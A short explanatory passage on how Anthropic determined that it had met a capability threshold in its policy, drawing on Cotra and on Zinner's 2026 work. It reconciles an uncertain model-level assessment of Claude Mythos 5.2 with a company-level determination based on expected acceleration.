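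On November 6, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The company had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told them it had determined that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

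A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.
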